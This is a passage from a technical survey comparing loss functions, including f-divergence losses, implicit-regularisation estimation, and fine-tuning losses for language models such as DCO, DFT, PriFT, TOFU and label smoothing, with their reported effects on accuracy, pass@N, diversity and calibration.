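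Fine-tuning removed the disadvantage in transfer for most objectives, probably because it changes the late layers most, which are where the objectives had made a difference. Five of the eight alternatives ended within 0.2 points of cross-entropy. The other three stayed 0.6 to 1.1 points behind, and for logit normalisation and cosine softmax most of the deficit came from one dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. The gain on ImageNet did not transfer either.

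### Losses from f-divergences

A newer family supplies losses that neither push forever nor push back. Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, start from the fact that the softmax solves an optimisation problem. It picks the probabilities with the highest average logit, minus a cost for being far from uniform. Replacing that cost with another convex function $f$ gives a new way to turn logits into probabilities and a matching loss:

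$$L = \max_{p}\Bigl(\sum_k p_k z_k - \sum_k f(p_k)\Bigr) + \sum_k f(y_k) - z_y$$

With $f(u) = u \log u$ this is cross-entropy. For any suitable $f$ the loss is convex in the logits, and the pull is again $1 - p$, with $p$ now the correct-class probability from the new rule. The most successful choice has a parameter $\alpha$ (unrelated to the smoothing strength):

$$f(u) = \frac{u^\alpha - 1 - \alpha(u - 1)}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)}$$

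As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the loss approaches cross-entropy. Above 1, the new rule can give a class a probability of exactly zero. To find where that happens, note that at the maximum $z_k - f'(p_k)$ has the same value for every class with a positive probability, and that a class drops out once its logit is too low to reach this value even at $p_k = 0$. Here $f'(1) = 0$ and $f'(0) = -1/(\alpha - 1)$. The correct class therefore gets a probability of exactly 1 as soon as its logit leads all the others by

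$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}$$

The loss is zero and flat beyond a lead of 2 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and a lead of 1 for $\alpha = 2$. The table gives the pull for two classes.

| Lead of the correct logit | Cross-entropy | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |

These losses stop far earlier than the altered cross-entropy of Neyshabur and colleagues. Roulet and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with each loss, keeping all other settings the same. Accuracy was 76.9% with cross-entropy, 77.6% with $\alpha = 1.5$ and 76.1% with $\alpha = 2$. Among eleven values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, accuracy was highest near 1.5.

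Two other members of the family did much worse, with 72.2% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 72.8% for the squared Hellinger divergence. The Hellinger loss requires far larger logits than cross-entropy. With 1,000 classes, to give the correct class a probability of 0.9, its logit must lead the others by about 9 under cross-entropy and, with the usual definition of the divergence, by about 99 under Hellinger. A network trained with the Hellinger loss at a learning rate chosen for cross-entropy may not reach that lead. Without training accuracies, we cannot tell whether these networks underfitted or overfitted, or whether $\alpha = 1.5$ did best because it regularised or because it trained faster. Roulet and colleagues also give only one accuracy per loss, with no margin of error, and they compared values of $\alpha$ on the same images they used for the final score.

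The 0.7-point gain is nevertheless close to what Kornblith and colleagues found with the same kind of network. Other recent results support parts of the 2021 pattern. In the 2025 MaxSup experiments, label smoothing again improved ImageNet accuracy and weakened frozen features. There is less reason to expect a gain with newer architectures, since Akhmedova and Körber's NGL loss hardly helped Swin transformers. Roulet and colleagues do not test calibration or transfer to new classes, so it is unknown whether a loss that stops also tightens the clusters.

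Results from related losses vary with the network and the number of classes. In *f-Divergence Based Classification*, Novello and Tonello (2024) use f-divergences to derive a different set of objectives. They report that one based on a new "shifted log" divergence was the most accurate in almost all their tests, which ranged from classifying images to decoding radio signals. They also observed that each architecture worked better with some objectives than with others. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) reports that training with some f-divergence objectives sometimes fails on datasets with many classes, such as CIFAR-100.

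### Estimating the regulariser a network behaves as if it had

Accuracy and training fit show that a loss changed the result, but not which explicit regulariser, if any, would have done the same. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose a way to measure this in a trained network. Suppose the final weights $\theta$ minimise the training loss $L$ plus some unknown regulariser $R$. At a minimum the two gradients must cancel:

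$$\nabla R(\theta) = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

One can compute the right-hand side. One then proposes a formula for $R$ with adjustable coefficients and chooses the coefficients that bring the two sides closest together. The quality of the match is

$$R^2_{\text{grad}} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \nabla L + \nabla R \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a regulariser that explains nothing.

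For a model with weights $(2, 1)$, the proposed penalty $\lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$ has gradient $\lambda\,(4, 2)$. If the loss gradient is $(-0.4, -0.2)$, then $\lambda = 0.1$ cancels it exactly. If the loss gradient is instead $(-0.4, 0.2)$, the best choice is $\lambda = 0.06$ and the score is only 0.36, because a simple weight penalty cannot account for all of that gradient.

Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on cases where they knew the correct penalty. It recovered weight penalties of intermediate strength that they had added to training, and the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression. They then trained 480 networks on MNIST with different amounts of dropout and fitted a weight penalty to each, but the penalty explained only a small part of the gradient. For ten of these networks, they removed the dropout, added the fitted penalty and retrained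 from the same starting weights. The median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither, although all the networks classified every training image correctly. A coefficient fitted this way is therefore only a hypothesis until retraining confirms it.

They did not vary the loss, but the method could be adapted to do so by training a network with an alternative loss, computing the gradient of plain cross-entropy at the final weights, and fitting a mixture of known penalties to it. Label smoothing could be used to check the method because its equivalent penalty is known. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fitted coefficient should be 0.11. Baikal's equivalent penalty is unknown. If cross-entropy with the fitted penalties matched Baikal's accuracy on MNIST, the case for regularisation would be much stronger. If it fell short even though the gradients matched closely,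 faster training would become the more likely explanation.

Such an experiment would face two difficulties. First, the penalties of interest all restrain the logits, so their gradients are similar, and Rudoler and colleagues show that coefficients become unreliable when the candidate penalties are similar. Second, the cross-entropy gradient keeps favouring larger weights throughout training, and the method cannot distinguish this remaining gradient from the effect of a penalty that restrains the weights. Rudoler and colleagues obtained positive coefficients even for networks trained without dropout or a weight penalty. A comparison of losses would therefore have to include plain cross-entropy networks as controls and track the estimates throughout training.

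## The shape of the loss in language-model training

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes. It reads some text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary. Every position in a text is one labelled example, and every token in the vocabulary is one class. Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, has about 256,000 of them. The usual loss adds up the cross-entropy over a text of $n$ tokens:

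$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t = -\log\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The product is the probability of the whole text, so small differences in $p_t$ compound. If every token of a 100-token answer has $p_t = 0.99$, the model would produce that exact answer 37% of the time. At 0.9, it would do so about three times in 100,000.

### One pass or several

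Overfitting is less of a concern in pretraining, where a model trains on a huge body of text and sees most of it about once. Because each passage is new to the model, the average gradient points towards lower loss on unseen text, and memorising one passage does little to lower the loss on the next. Duplicated passages are an exception. The text itself also limits the model's confidence, because a common phrase recurs with different continuations, and cross-entropy is then lowest when the model spreads probability across them.

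Fine-tuning uses far smaller datasets than pretraining, often for several passes, and each prompt usually comes with a single response. The model can keep lowering its loss by raising that response's probability towards 1. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that the model then neglects rare patterns in the new data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining.

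A model can forget even when it sees each training example only once. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, for one pass over 100,000 worked solutions. With cross-entropy, the share of test problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 64.1% to 55.5%.

### Success over many attempts

Researchers call this measure pass@N, where $N$ is the number of attempts. It is useful when a program can check the answers, as with computer code or formal proofs, because one correct attempt is enough. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The table gives the results on 500 test problems, in per cent.

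| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

The success rate of single answers (pass@1) kept rising while the success rate over many attempts (pass@$N$) collapsed. This can happen only when the rates are averaged over several problems, because a model that solves one problem with probability $p$ solves it at least once in $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which rises with $p$. For example, a model that is always right on one problem and always wrong on another has a pass@1 of 50%, and more attempts don't help. A model with a 10% chance on each has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@50 of 99%.

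Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to overconfidence. With every pass over the training data, the model gave a higher probability to the answer it reached by always taking the likeliest token, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. Training on the easiest problems harmed the model most, and late in the first pass, further steps on them already raised the pass@256 loss on the test set.

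Their remedy, direct coverage optimisation (DCO), minimises minus the logarithm of the chance of producing the reference answer at least once in $N$ attempts:

$$L = -\log\bigl(1-(1-p)^N\bigr)$$

In this formula $p$ is the probability of the whole answer. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times

$$F = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For $N = 256$, this factor is 0.88 at $p = 0.001$, 0.21 at $p = 0.01$ and practically zero at $p = 0.1$. As with focal loss, the factor shrinks but never turns negative, so the loss for a single answer is still lowest when the model gives that answer probability 1. Training becomes very slow, however, once $p$ is well above $1/N$.

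DCO gave higher pass@N than cross-entropy over a wide range of $N$, but each setting worked best when the $N$ in the loss was close to the number of attempts at test time. The trade-off also appeared when the model wrote out its reasoning. After five training passes, DCO with $N = 64$ had a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy (64.3% against 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% against 9.9%). Cross-entropy did less harm in this setting, where the model's confidence also grew less.

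In theorem proving, Chen and colleagues applied the factor to each step of a proof. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the best setting proved 39.5% of the theorems in the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 37.4% for cross-entropy. Five models with different settings together proved 43.6%, while one cross-entropy model with five times as many attempts proved 39.5%. Five cross-entropy models from separate training runs would have been a fairer comparison, because their mistakes would also have differed.

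### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

DCO weakens the pull where the model is confident, whereas Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, get large gains from weakening it where the model is unsure. Their losses are generalised cross-entropy with $q$ allowed to exceed 1. Most of their experiments use $q = 1$, which is mean absolute error, $1-p$, and pulls very little on tokens the model gives low probability.

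*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) derives the same gradient in a different way. The gradient of $-\log p$ is the gradient of $-p$ divided by $p$, which gives unlikely tokens a very large weight. The paper's method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels this weighting by multiplying each token's loss by $p$ and treating that factor as a constant. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), which studies training on long reasoning traces, describes the $-p$ loss as recently popularised.

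Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models for one pass over 67,000 worked maths solutions. They also tried cross-entropy restricted to tokens with $p \ge 0.2$. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single answer, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, $p \ge 0.2$ only | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
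| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Dropping the unlikely tokens worked about as well as the new loss, so the new loss's gain comes mainly from ignoring those tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the least likely tenth of tokens caused most of the harm. Such a token may be a mistake in the solution, or just one of several ways to phrase a step.

Some of the gain may come from sharper output distributions rather than better mathematical ability. Suppose a context has two good continuations that occur in a ratio of 80 to 20. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the more common one a probability of 0.8, while $1-p$ is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 1. Li and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, where a model that has dropped its less likely options makes fewer errors. Sampling from the cross-entropy models at a lower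 temperature would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How the base model changes the best loss

The advantage of $1-p$ disappears on tasks where the base model has less prior knowledge. Li and colleagues used the average probability the model assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning as a rough measure of this knowledge. This average was about 0.8 for maths, 0.5 to 0.6 for medical questions, and below 0.1 for puzzles about words drawn with keyboard characters.

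On the medical questions, the two losses were within two points of each other for all four models. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% with cross-entropy and none with $1-p$. Cross-entropy also did better at instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions paired with responses) in seven low-resource languages, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.2% with cross-entropy and 13.3% with $1-p$. Cross-entropy did better because the pull of $1-p$ is weak when $p$ is small. At $p = 0.01$, typical of the puzzles, $1-p$ barely trains the model. In an untrained model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, its pull would be about 0.000004.

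Tasks differ in more than familiarity, so comparisons within one task are better evidence. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the same general instructions and had an automatic judge compare the responses. The $1-p$ model won 41% of the comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. In maths, its lead grew steadily from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. However, the larger models also had lower learning rates, with a fiftyfold drop from the smallest model to the largest in the instruction experiment, so size may not account for the whole trend.

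The quality of the labels matters too. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-14B reached 95.0% with cross-entropy and 93.4% with $1-p$. After Li and colleagues corrupted some labels, it reached 27.0% and 91.6%. The base model was the same, but the better loss had changed. (They describe the corruption as small, which makes a fall to near chance level surprising. In the image experiments described earlier, cross-entropy kept 82% accuracy with 40% of labels randomised.)

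The paper's theory has the same dependence. It compares how fast each loss reduces errors at the first instant of training. In the proof, for a strong base model, $1-p$ reduces errors faster only if the share of wrong labels exceeds a threshold. So the best shape seems to depend on how well the model already predicts the targets and how reliable those targets are.

### One good answer or many different ones

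DFT raises the accuracy of single answers much more reliably than it raises pass@N. Wang and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy on five maths benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem. Each cell gives the average accuracy of one answer, then pass@16, both in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0; 64.1 | 29.9; 66.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.5; 55.5 | 23.2; 55.0 |
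| DFT | 35.9; 53.9 | 36.4; 57.4 |
| Frozen weights (PriFT-prob) | 39.7; 68.6 | 36.7; 63.8 |
| Frozen selection (PriFT-mass) | 40.7; 69.6 | 39.2; 65.6 |

On the first model, DFT gained 12 points on single answers and lost 1.7 points on pass@16. The 1.7-point drop is too small to treat as a real decline. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, and *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) estimates that its own experiment on grade-school maths could have missed real differences of two to three points at pass@8 and pass@32. It is clearer that the large gain on single answers brought almost no gain on pass@16.

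Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a feedback loop. DFT weights each token by its current probability, so the weight of an already likely token grows as training raises its probability, while the weight of an unlikely token falls further. After DFT training, the model had almost no uncertainty about a large fraction of tokens. PriFT-prob takes the weight from a frozen copy of the original model. If $p_0$ is a token's original probability and $p$ is its current probability, the pull is $p_0(1-p)$. A token that starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.9 then has a pull of 0.01, compared with 0.09 under DFT. PriFT-mass uses the frozen copy to select tokens and trains on those with ordinary cross-entropy.

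All these weights are positive or zero, so they can strengthen or weaken the pull towards the labelled token but never reverse it, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. Their method completes ordinary fine-tuning, freezes the resulting change, and then learns how strongly to apply it at each token. It chooses the strengths, which can be negative, to make predictions as certain as possible. Across three models, it beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points in average single-answer accuracy on maths problems, which fits the idea that sharper output helps single answers.

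Klypa and Cherednichenko tested losses with the opposite effect, including focal loss and GEM. GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed at a training temperature $T$ below 1, while the model later generates text at temperature 1. The lower training temperature makes the predictions used in the loss more confident, so the gradient shrinks sooner. Their own loss, TOFU, multiplies GEM's gradient by the factor $g$ from focal loss. A model fully trained with GEM would give the same result as a cross-entropy model run at a higher temperature, but they argue that fine-tuning stops long before a model is fully trained.

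The next table compares the pulls. The last column gives the best probability for the more common of two continuations that occur in an 80:20 ratio. The GEM and TOFU rows assume that only two tokens have nonzero probability, and the DCO row treats the whole answer as one token.

| Loss | Pull at $p = 0.01$ | At 0.5 | At 0.99 | Best $p$, 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-p$, or DFT | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 1 |
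| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.72 |
| GEM, $T = 0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.000003 | 0.63 |
| TOFU, same settings | 1.07 | 0.30 | 0.00000003 | 0.59 |
| DCO, $N = 256$ | 0.21 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.50 |

The measured diversity follows the last column only roughly. Klypa and Cherednichenko asked fine-tuned models to write several stories from one prompt and scored the overlap between the stories from 0 to 100. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the overlap was 11.4 before fine-tuning, 22.5 with cross-entropy, 16.8 with focal loss, 14.3 with GEM and 12.7 with TOFU. GEM gave more varied stories than focal loss, although its best $p$ in the table is higher. An automatic judge rated the quality at 4.8 out of 5 for cross-entropy and 4.6 for TOFU. Another loss, λ-PR, gives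 no weight to tokens above a set probability. It cut the overlap to 3.7, but the quality fell to 2.5.

TOFU gave the highest chance of at least one correct answer in all nine combinations of model and maths benchmark, but its average accuracy was lower than cross-entropy's in eight of them. On grade-school problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

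### After reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning often prepares a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts and receives a reward for correct ones. If those attempts vary little, the model has less to learn from. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with many losses, including generalised cross-entropy and versions restricted to likely or unlikely tokens, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, cross-entropy on only the likely tokens gave the best score before reinforcement learning and the worst after it. Success over many attempts did not reliably predict the final ranking either.

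Wang and colleagues saw a similar reversal with Qwen3-8B-Base. Before reinforcement learning, the DFT model was 13 points ahead of the model fine-tuned with cross-entropy. Afterwards, the cross-entropy model scored 42.7% on single answers and the DFT model 39.6%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT kept a lead of three points. PriFT-mass scored highest on single answers with both models.

### Label smoothing and large vocabularies

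With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 256,000 tokens, label smoothing gives the correct token a target of 0.90 and every other token 0.0000004. The pull is $0.90 - p$, almost the same as with ten classes. But the correct logit is 14.7 above the others at the optimum, compared with 4.5 for ten classes, so the limit on the logits is much looser.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. They tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three datasets, with and without label smoothing, and tested them on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing lowered the calibration error in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. For models tuned on one of the datasets, smoothing reduced the error on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 5.0% to 1.2% for LLaMA3-8B and from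 34.1% to 2.0% for Gemma2-2B. The results table doesn't include temperature-scaled models, and temperature scaling removed most of smoothing's advantage in image classifiers.

The benefit also extends to languages outside the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned similar models on data in high-resource languages and tested them on the same questions in 42 languages. The figures below show accuracy and then calibration error, in per cent, for one tuning dataset.

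| Model | Before tuning | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6; 5.1 | 37.2; 31.7 | 37.0; 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4; 4.1 | 37.2; 5.3 | 37.4; 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 43.1; 2.3 | 43.9; 7.1 | 43.8; 3.2 |

In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, ordinary tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing prevented much of that increase. On a second benchmark, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question, smoothing lowered the error every time, but sometimes only slightly, for example from 15.9% to 15.3%.

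It is less clear whether a large vocabulary weakens label smoothing. Huang and colleagues found that smoothing clearly helped a LLaMA3 model with 8 billion parameters, but helped the 3-billion and 1-billion versions much less. They explain this with a lower bound on the entropy of the predictions. The bound rises with vocabulary size and falls as the model's internal vectors get longer. A small model with a large vocabulary would therefore be unable to become very confident, so smoothing would have no overconfidence to correct.

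Gemma2-2B fits this account poorly. It has short vectors and one of the largest vocabularies, yet it gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a step that caps its logits, which they say lets the model become overconfident. Their own theorem implies the opposite, because smaller logits raise the minimum entropy. The comparison between model sizes suggests that small models can benefit less from smoothing, but it does not show that vocabulary size is the reason.

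Both studies measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the model only ranks a few options. Free generation is a harder test. When sampling at temperature 1, a model that matched the smoothed targets exactly would pick an arbitrary token about one time in ten, so a 100-token answer would almost always contain at least one. Always choosing the most likely token would avoid this, but it would also remove the variety that pass@N depends on.
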